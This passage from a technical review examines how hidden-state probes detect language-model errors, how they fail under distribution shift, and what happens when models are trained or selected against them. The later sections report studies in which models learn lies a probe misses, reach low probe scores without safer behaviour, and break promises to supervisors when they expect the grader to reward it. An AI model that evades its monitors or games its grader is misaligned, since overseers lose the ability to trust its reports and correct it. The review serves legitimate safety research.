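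*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) reports more success with questions about company filings. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters read an excerpt and calculated a figure, such as a percentage change. An answer counted as confident if all eight resamples agreed with it. On FinQA, a set of about 6,100 such questions, 15 to 23% of the confident answers were wrong. The table shows AUROCs for detecting these errors among confident answers.

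| Signal | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single output signal | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| Output signals combined | 0.646 | 0.540 | 0.646 |
| Probe before the answer | 0.727 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| Probe averaged over the answer | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |

A baseline of 0.5 is too low for these numbers. In a pilot, the same kind of probe reached 0.625 on a network with random weights, because even an untrained network's hidden states reflect surface features of the text.

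The two studies measure different things, so they do not conflict. Sadeghi and Becker compared two kinds of wrong answer, defined by how much the model's samples varied. Entropy measures nearly the same variation, so it should distinguish them well. Wang compared right and wrong answers on which the samples agreed equally, which leaves little for output signals to contribute. Sadeghi and Becker also trained their probe to predict whether any of the six answers would be correct, not to detect errors. They did not test whether a probe could tell confident errors from equally confident correct answers.

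The errors also differed because each FinQA question comes with a filing that contains every number the model needs, while a model that never learned who directed a film has no correct information to use. In 38 to 53% of the confident errors on FinQA, the model's reasoning contained all the right numbers but reached a wrong result. On these errors, the probe's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for the combined output signals.

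Most of the probe's advantage was already present before the model began to answer. It probably comes largely from detecting the kinds of question that the model gets wrong, rather than from detecting a mistake. The probe is still useful for choosing which answers to review. The 20% of all answers that it ranks as riskiest include 40% of Qwen's confident errors, 33% of Gemma's and 26% of Llama's, so reviewers who check only those answers still miss most confident errors. Ranking by P(True) instead gives 23%, 22% and 7%.

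For questions that test knowledge, a probe may only reflect the model's choice of answer. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) calculated the difference between average hidden states for correct and incorrect answers in 12 models. On three knowledge benchmarks, the resulting direction mostly reflected which answer the model had chosen, and it had a lower AUROC than the model's outputs in every case.

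TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, was an exception. On this benchmark, the direction did better than the outputs in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. This suggests that hidden states can mark a misconception as false even when the model's output favours it. But the advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the outputs of larger models come to match the hidden states.

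### Failures in long reasoning

A long chain of reasoning can fail in several ways, and the right response depends on how it failed. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. They restarted each failed attempt from many intermediate points, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. They considered an attempt lost by a given point if at most 10% of the continuations succeeded from that point and from every later one.

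They then trained a probe to predict whether an attempt's final answer was correct. The probe missed a failure if it assigned a wrong answer at least a 50% probability of being correct.

| Kind of failure | Share of failures, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost from the start | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Lost at a particular step | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Never lost | 9% | 49% | 47% |

Overall, the probe missed about 78% of the 8B model's failures, in large part because of the 50% threshold. About 83% of all attempts succeeded, so a well-calibrated probe will rarely put the chance of failure above 50%. The cost rule for escalation would usually set a much lower threshold.

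The probe was best at detecting failed attempts that could have succeeded until the very end, perhaps because the model had not settled on an answer. It was worse at detecting failures in which the model had committed to a wrong path at a particular step, which resemble confident errors. After adjusting for problem difficulty, length, the answer's position and the initial chance of success, the probe still missed the second kind of failure more often than the first, by 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 for the 4B model.

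This pattern limits how much a system can gain by retrying flagged answers. A retry can fix an attempt that could have succeeded all along, and a fresh start may fix one that went wrong partway. But over half of the failures had no realistic chance from the start, and those need a stronger model or a person.

Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on how often the continuations succeeded. It reversed the first probe's order, scoring attempts lost at a particular step lower than attempts never lost. The hidden states therefore contain some information about the kind of failure, but what a probe extracts depends on its training. The different labels alone may not explain the reversal, because the probes also differed in other ways.

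Part of the first probe's success came from information available without hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used 11 features of the text. When the researchers removed the effects of length, difficulty, problem source and answer form, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72, so these variables accounted for just over a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

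Finding the step that ruined an attempt was harder still. For the 4B model, probes trained for this task came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time on average, no better than a rule that always picked the same relative position late in the attempt (46.9%). A processing mistake may have lowered the probes' score, because the stored hidden states often came from slightly too early in the text.

### Does truth look the same in every subject?

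A probe trained on one dataset may transfer well to another or not at all, according to results from 2025 and 2026. A designer could use the same probe everywhere if the model represented truth in one direction for all subjects. In *ICR Probe* (2025), three detectors lost 8.6 to 11.7% of their AUROC on average when tested on a dataset they had not trained on. Wang's probes lost 0.07 to 0.16 between FinQA and another set of financial questions, and then usually did worse than output signals. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a detector trained on trivia averaged 0.73 on DROP, a reading test, and reached 0.85 for one model. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026), the AUROC for detecting wrong reasoning steps varied from 0.59 to 0.91, depending on which dataset the researchers left out of training.

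Dubanowska and colleagues found that their linear probe barely transferred between datasets, with an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth and 0.51 on SQuAD. Part of the reason is that RAGTruth mixes three tasks with different hallucination rates. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers when writing text from structured data, compared with 46 to 52% on the other two tasks. A rule that flagged every answer to the structured-data task had an AUROC of 0.71, close to the published detectors' 0.70 to 0.75. A probe can learn to recognise that task, but this doesn't help on a dataset without it.

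Other evidence supports a more general direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, than probes trained on MMLU itself. Armstrong and colleagues found similar directions across their three knowledge benchmarks, but these were nearly at right angles to the direction for TruthfulQA. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) likewise reports that most pairs of tasks had dissimilar directions and that probes transferred only between similar ones. Kumaran and colleagues found that the signals for whether an error was correctable were also specific to the task.

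*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It proposes that a model has some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work in only one, and that a probe trained on one subject learns a mixture of the two. The paper's probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but were close to guessing (AUROC about 0.55) when a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all of these cases together did well on all of them, so a direction that covers them all exists.

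They also found that the usual measure of similarity between directions can be misleading. Two probes can look almost unrelated by this measure and still rank answers in much the same way, because hidden states barely vary along most of their thousands of dimensions, and differences between the probes there have little effect on their scores. When the researchers weighted dimensions by how much the hidden states varied along them, similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the usual measure.

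Adding "not" to statements can reverse a probe's scores. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on statements without "not". In layers 4 to 10, the probes had nearly perfect AUROCs on such statements but AUROCs near 0 on negated ones, where they scored true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds. A designer who chose the earliest layer that worked on the training set would therefore have chosen a probe that failed on negated statements.

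### Why a threshold can fail when the AUROC holds

Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a new setting, perhaps with a different prompt format, the scores all rise by 1 or all fall by 1.

| Scores | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
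|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 5% | 64% |
| All higher by 1 | 0.92 | 26% | 91% |
| All lower by 1 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 26% |

If new conditions shift all of a monitor's scores up or down without changing their order, the AUROC stays the same. But with the threshold unchanged, the monitor either raises many more false alarms or misses most errors. The missed errors are harder to notice, because a monitor that rarely interrupts anyone seems to be working well.

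In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), probes that detect unsafe prompts had thresholds set for 5% false alarms on one collection of harmless prompts. With the same thresholds, they flagged 27 to 31% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble dangerous ones. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a probe exceeded the same threshold 10% of the time on ordinary text, 3.8% on answers full of numbers and 12.7% on chat instructions. A change of language can increase false alarms even more, as it did with the Swahili conversations.

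Statistical guarantees also weaken in new conditions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests probes that predict when a robot's control model will fail. One calibration method met its false-alarm target in 57 to 71% of runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on new ones. Another method, Learn-then-Test, met its targets on new tasks much more often, but it sometimes leaves the designer without a monitor because it returns no threshold when the calibration data cannot support the target.

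A cautious threshold can tolerate some change in the data. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that checks medical summaries for omissions, with thresholds designed to keep a measure of risk below 15%. When the researchers applied thresholds from one dataset to another, the risk stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The risk had started well below the limit, and this margin absorbed much of the shift. But the thresholds were no longer efficient, and the researchers recommend recalibrating them for each new setting.

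### When the model changes

If an updated model arranges its hidden states differently, the old probe's weights no longer fit. A designer can try to translate the probe by fitting a linear map between the two models' hidden states on neutral text, which requires no labelled errors. Sadeghi and Becker did this between models from different families, and the translated probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance AUROC.

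A probe that keeps 85% of its advantage over guessing can still miss many more errors. An AUROC of 0.97, for example, would fall to 0.90. With bell-shaped scores and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of errors the probe catches would fall from about 84% to 57%.

Training can also change how a model's truth directions relate to each other. Ying and colleagues tested whether probes for other kinds of truth could detect answers changed to please the user. Such probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 in the original Llama 70B but only 0.62 in the version trained for chat. A designer who tested transfer on an earlier version would therefore have to repeat the test on the later one.

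Another option is to keep the old model and run the new model's answers through it. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes for invented names, dates and citations also worked on text written by other models. This requires an extra pass through the old model, and it cannot detect anything specific to the new model's internal activity.

### Recalibration and better training data

Recalibration is the simplest remedy for shifted scores. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, the researchers reset the threshold on half of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and measured about 5% false alarms on the other half, averaged over many random splits. A threshold set on a single sample of 125 prompts is less reliable, since by chance its actual false-alarm rate would usually fall between about 2% and 9%. Implanted BCIs often need daily recalibration because of similar shifts.

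A new threshold cannot fix a probe that ranks cases poorly. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the best transferred probes caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts, close to the 86.0% for probes trained on the new model, but probes transferred by another method caught only 6.2%. Dubanowska and colleagues' probe, with an AUROC of 0.51, would catch barely more than 5% of errors at that false-alarm rate, so it would need retraining with new labels.

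Training on more varied data is another remedy. Ying and colleagues showed that it works for the kinds of falsehood included in training, but not that it works for other kinds. The earlier results with guard models suggest that it often doesn't.

Combining signals usually helps a little. Adding output signals to Wang's probe raised the AUROC in five of six comparisons, by between 0.008 and 0.030, and lowered it in the sixth. But when Wang split the review budget between answers with suspicious output signals and answers the probe ranked as risky, the share of Llama's confident errors that reviewers saw fell from 26% to 16%.

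Combined scores also need their own calibration. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a monitor for physics problems on which a model tends to take misleading shortcuts. Adding other features to the hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.772, but also raised the calibration error from 0.104 to 0.171. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, both versions missed 71.4% of the cases.

### Auditing the answers that nobody flagged

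If people review only flagged answers, they never learn how many errors the monitor misses. A random audit of unflagged answers can estimate this number. In the earlier example, 10,000 answers included 500 errors, and the monitor flagged 825 answers, 350 of them wrong. That leaves 150 errors among 9,175 unflagged answers. Checking 500 of these at random would turn up about eight errors, which implies about 147 among all the unflagged answers and a hit rate of 70%, the share of all errors that the monitor flagged.

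With only eight errors found, the estimate is rough, and the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 85%. If auditors checked 300 unflagged answers and found no errors, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged answers were wrong. The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every error, so they need a source of truth other than the model.

The argument for audits is statistical, and none of the studies above tested them in use. But an audit doesn't depend on the score, so it can find confident errors that the score misses. It also supplies new labels for recalibration. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a method that compares predictions with outcomes as they arrive and raises an alarm when calibration drifts. The method is designed to allow checks at any time without raising its false-alarm rate. In simulations it was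 much slower to detect a shift that affected only some cases, so an audit should also sample each important group of users or tasks separately.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Most of these tests used models much smaller than the leading ones. Wang, Sadeghi and Becker, and Subhnil and colleagues used models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and Ying and colleagues' main model had 70 billion. The probes companies have described for their own leading models mostly detect misuse rather than wrong answers. Larger models may make fewer errors that they could have corrected, so a greater share of their remaining errors would be confident ones, but these studies cannot show whether this happens.

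Tests on long agent tasks are even rarer. Wang's models answered single questions in at most 400 tokens, whereas an agent may take 1,000 steps before anyone checks the result. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would interrupt 63% of error-free 1,000-step runs, if its mistakes were independent. Steps are also harder to label, because one that seemed reasonable may prove to be a mistake only after the agent discovers something later. To estimate a monitor's hit rate on such tasks, auditors would have to check complete runs, including those the monitor never flagged.

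## What happens when a model is trained or selected against its monitor

A speller's user wants the monitor to catch mistakes, because the user has to delete every wrong letter it misses. Users were not rewarded for hiding a response to a real error, even when error potentials served as a reward for a robot arm or as feedback for Liu and colleagues' volunteers. But if developers train a language model on its monitor's score, training rewards a lower score whether or not the answer is right.

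Developers create this pressure most directly when they use the monitor's score as a reward or penalty, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest their evaluation signal could serve as a reward. Developers can also create it unintentionally, by removing flagged answers from the next model's training data or by releasing whichever of several versions of a model has the fewest flags.

### Two ways to lower the score

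Suppose that training maximises

J = R − λM

where R is the average task reward, M is the average monitor score and λ sets the weight of the penalty. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0, and let M be the share of answers that the monitor flags. With an error rate e, a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f, this becomes

J = (1 − e) − λ[eh + (1 − e)f]

The table starts from the invented monitor used earlier, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and sets λ to 1.

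| Change | Answers wrong | Answers flagged | J | Share wrong among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 24% | 0.56 | 5% |
| Half as many errors | 10% | 17% | 0.73 | 2% |
| Hit rate falls to 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.70 | 20% |
| Monitor never flags anything | 20% | 0% | 0.80 | 20% |

Making fewer errors raises J, but so does making the errors harder for the monitor to read. In this example, silencing the monitor completely raises J more than halving the errors does.

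The comparison is worse if the task reward is the same for right and wrong answers, for example because human raters accept convincing false statements. Halving the errors then leaves R unchanged and raises J by only 0.07, while the drop in hit rate still raises J by 0.14.

The formula does not determine which change training will produce. Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* that training generally produces the change that is easiest to learn. A monitor may therefore keep working if the intended behaviour is easier to learn than evading the monitor.

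### Rewarding a model for being confident

Some researchers have trained models by rewarding only the models' own confidence. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) describes runs on two small models in which confidence rose while accuracy on the MATH problems fell to zero.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), confidence rewards helped early in training, but the models' responses then shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The models also became more repetitive and more confident without getting better at solving problems.

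A model's answers deteriorate in different ways depending on how the reward measures confidence. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) explains that rewarding the probability of a whole answer favours short answers, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average entropy favours repetition, because repeated tokens are easy to predict. The paper concludes that tuning can't prevent eventual collapse, although some of these rewards fail more slowly than others.

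These rewards use first-order signals. A probe trained on labelled errors might be a better reward, since its score is at least somewhat related to the truth at the start of training.

### A lie detector that influences the labels

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe to help label training data. Each of their 65,000 examples contains background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples to detect the false answers. For the other 95%, simulated labellers valued a truthful answer at 1, a lie the probe missed at 2 and a lie it caught at −1. These values represent people who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it.

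If the probe catches a share h of lies (its hit rate), lying at random earns an average reward of 2 − 3h, which exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only when h is below one third. But when Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, over 85% of its answers were lies whenever the hit rate was below about 70%. GRPO generates several answers to each question and reinforces those with the highest reward, so it can selectively reinforce the lies that the probe misses. The average hit rate before training was a poor predictor of how well the probe would work once the model was trained against it.

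Three conditions affected the outcome:

- **The probe's hit rate.** With a hit rate of 95%, 8% of the GRPO-trained model's answers were lies, compared with 93% when the hit rate was 57%.
- **The training method.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so it cannot try out new lies. It kept lies below 25% at realistic hit rates.
- **The penalty for drifting from the starting model.** At a hit rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lies close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers.

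Almost all the lies from the model trained with the weakest probe scored below the threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of these lies but also raised more false alarms. These results come from one dataset, which was deliberately labeled so that an undetected lie was worth more than the truth.

### Rewarding corrections instead of silence

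Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire (*Features as Rewards*, 2026) had more success using probes to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B. They first used probes to find claims in the model's long answers that were probably false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each claim, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections. To discourage empty or garbled replies, the researchers multiplied this score by ratings for legibility and relevance to get the reward.

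The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any correction, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer, which made the text that followed more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The original model, with the same monitor and inserted corrections but no training, reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so roughly half of the improvement did not depend on using probes as a reward. The trained model's answers still contained about 63 checkable claims on average, so its contribution did not come from saying less.

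The reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text from the model in training. The model in training therefore could not raise its reward just by rearranging its own hidden states. But Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model, so using a frozen copy does not guarantee honesty. The difference in incentives may matter more. Cundy and Gleave's setup rewarded an undetected lie twice as much as the truth, whereas the Goodfire experiment rewarded an undetected false correction no more than a good one.

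Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might eventually make evasion easier than learning to correct mistakes. The probes that found the false claims were not part of the reward. On the trained model's answers, they caught 56% of hallucinations, and 85% of their flags were correct. Their AUROC on validation data was 0.94, but we can't compare AUROC with those percentages to tell whether training weakened the probes.

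### Penalising the hidden states directly

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applies a penalty to the model's hidden states during training. With a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero, but the models still complied with many harmful requests. Their hidden states had crossed the probe's boundary without a matching change in behaviour.

When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmful answers became much less common. The same method raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The score measures whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. These gains may be slightly inflated because the researchers chose the stage of training that scored best on the same 100 prompts.

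A low probe score didn't always mean a good answer. The models trained against harmfulness probes almost never refused openly, and often produced garbled text or answered a different, harmless question. The model trained for honesty stayed coherent and challenged false premises.

New probes still detected dishonesty in the trained model with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested the probes on ready-made examples of honest and dishonest text. Probes that work on such examples can fail on a model's own answers, as Lee and colleagues found for factual errors.

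*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on toxic comments and added a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times a probe's toxicity score. This is the two-term objective with its signs reversed. Of the model's replies to 100 prompts, 38% were toxic without the penalty and 35% with it. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942 afterwards, compared with 0.974 after training without the penalty, and a new probe reached 0.973.

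The small fall in AUROC may understate the damage to a monitor with a fixed threshold. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training lowered the scores of all replies but mostly preserved their order, as in the earlier example of shifted scores.

### Filtering data and choosing between versions

Removing flagged answers from training data creates a similar pressure. In the earlier example with 10,000 answers, deleting everything the monitor flagged would lower the error rate from 5% to 1.6%, but the remaining errors would all be ones the monitor missed. A model trained on this data might make fewer errors overall, but the errors it learned would be harder for the same monitor to detect.

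In another experiment, which is close to filtering, Wehner and Fritz generated five replies to each prompt and used DPO to train the model to prefer the reply the probe scored least toxic to the one it scored most toxic. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe used in training still had an AUROC of 0.977. This kind of selection therefore need not ruin a probe, although the experiment used one small model and a single run.

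Choosing the version with the fewest flags can select a worse model, even without further training. Suppose version A gets 5% of answers wrong and the monitor catches 70% of its errors, while version B gets 6% wrong and the monitor catches 40%. If the monitor also flags 5% of each version's correct answers, it flags 8.3% of A's answers and 7.1% of B's. A developer who counted flags would choose B, even though B makes more errors and more than twice as many go unflagged.

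Selecting models by a monitor's score still usually makes the score less misleading than training on it does. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with a developer whose training methods produce an acceptable model 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of acceptable models and 10% of the others. If the developer tries methods at random until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being acceptable. If the developer instead trains models to pass a test that is easy to evade, nearly all of them may pass, and the chance that a passing model is acceptable stays close to 10%.

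The 50% figure depends on picking methods at random. In practice, developers use earlier results to decide what to try next, which makes selection more like training. Their methods may also share a weakness, in which case trying more of them helps little. If 1% of models are acceptable and those models are only twice as likely as the others to pass the test, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being acceptable.

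### Models that adapt to the grader

Training may also teach a model to act on its beliefs about how its work will be judged. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies were trained on documents stating that the automated grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others on documents that swapped these preferences.

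The researchers then gave the models a coding task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they stated that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

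The late version also sided more with the grader on harmless coding style choices. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grew during training, while the balance of influence among users, leadership and an invented EU law changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the late version was simply better at absorbing documents.

Højmark and colleagues count a monitor used after release as a kind of grader. If the same tendency extends to these monitors, a model might behave well mainly where it expects to be monitored. A low flag rate in tests would then be weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

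The experiment did not include an error probe, so it does not show that the models changed their hidden states to avoid one. It covers a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. Internal monitors might help detect this tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a monitor of hidden states found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the model had written nothing about grading. Other researchers have demonstrated deliberate evasion of internal monitors in research settings.

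### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to keep the monitor out of training, so that no reward, data filter or choice between model versions depends on its score. This removes the direct pressure to evade the monitor, but other training can still make it less accurate. When Wehner and Fritz trained their model with a text classifier instead of a probe, the AUROC of probes not used in training fell to 0.866.

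Keeping the monitor out of training also gives up a potentially useful training signal. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of good behaviour, so developers have to decide which to use and which to hold back. An error probe is a good one to hold back if developers can check answers another way during training, such as by running code or looking up facts.

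If developers do train on a monitor, they can keep a second one out of training as a check. In the toxicity experiments with DPO, held-out probes kept an AUROC of 0.938 when one probe supplied the training signal and 0.994 when ten did. But the held-out probes were the same kind of classifier as the training probes and read the same layer, so a change that defeated one could easily defeat the others. A held-out monitor that used different labels, or a different kind of signal, would be a stronger check. Any held-out monitor stops being an independent check once developers use its score to choose between versions of the model.

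Retraining the probe after each model update corrects for changes in how the model arranges its hidden states. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this after ordinary fine-tuning, with no monitor involved in training. In models whose refusals had weakened, an old probe that read the last token before the reply kept 38% of its original d′, while a retrained one kept 67%. Probes that read the harmful request kept essentially all of theirs, with or without retraining. Choosing a stable token position may therefore help more than retraining the probe.

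Retraining also requires enough new errors to learn from. After the training with a text classifier, Wehner and Fritz's retrained probes scored only 0.770, while the old held-out probes scored 0.866. More of the information was still there, because the old probes could find it, so the retrained ones may have had too few toxic replies to learn from. An error probe will have the same problem when a model improves and makes fewer errors.

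Nanda worries more about repeatedly retraining a probe while the model trains, because the model could end up with hidden states that no simple probe can read. This did not happen in the experiments with continuously updated probes, but those used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and much longer training might give a different result.

Checking answers against ground truth is the most important safeguard because it can show whether the model is making fewer errors or the monitor is detecting fewer of them. In the table at the start of this section, the number of flags falls in both cases, but an audit of 100 unflagged answers would find about 2 errors if the model had improved and about 20 if the monitor's hit rate had dropped. Developers should run this check after every update that changes the flag rate, especially one that lowers it. Auditors should sample answers from ordinary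 use, not from a separate test, because a model may behave differently when it expects to be graded.
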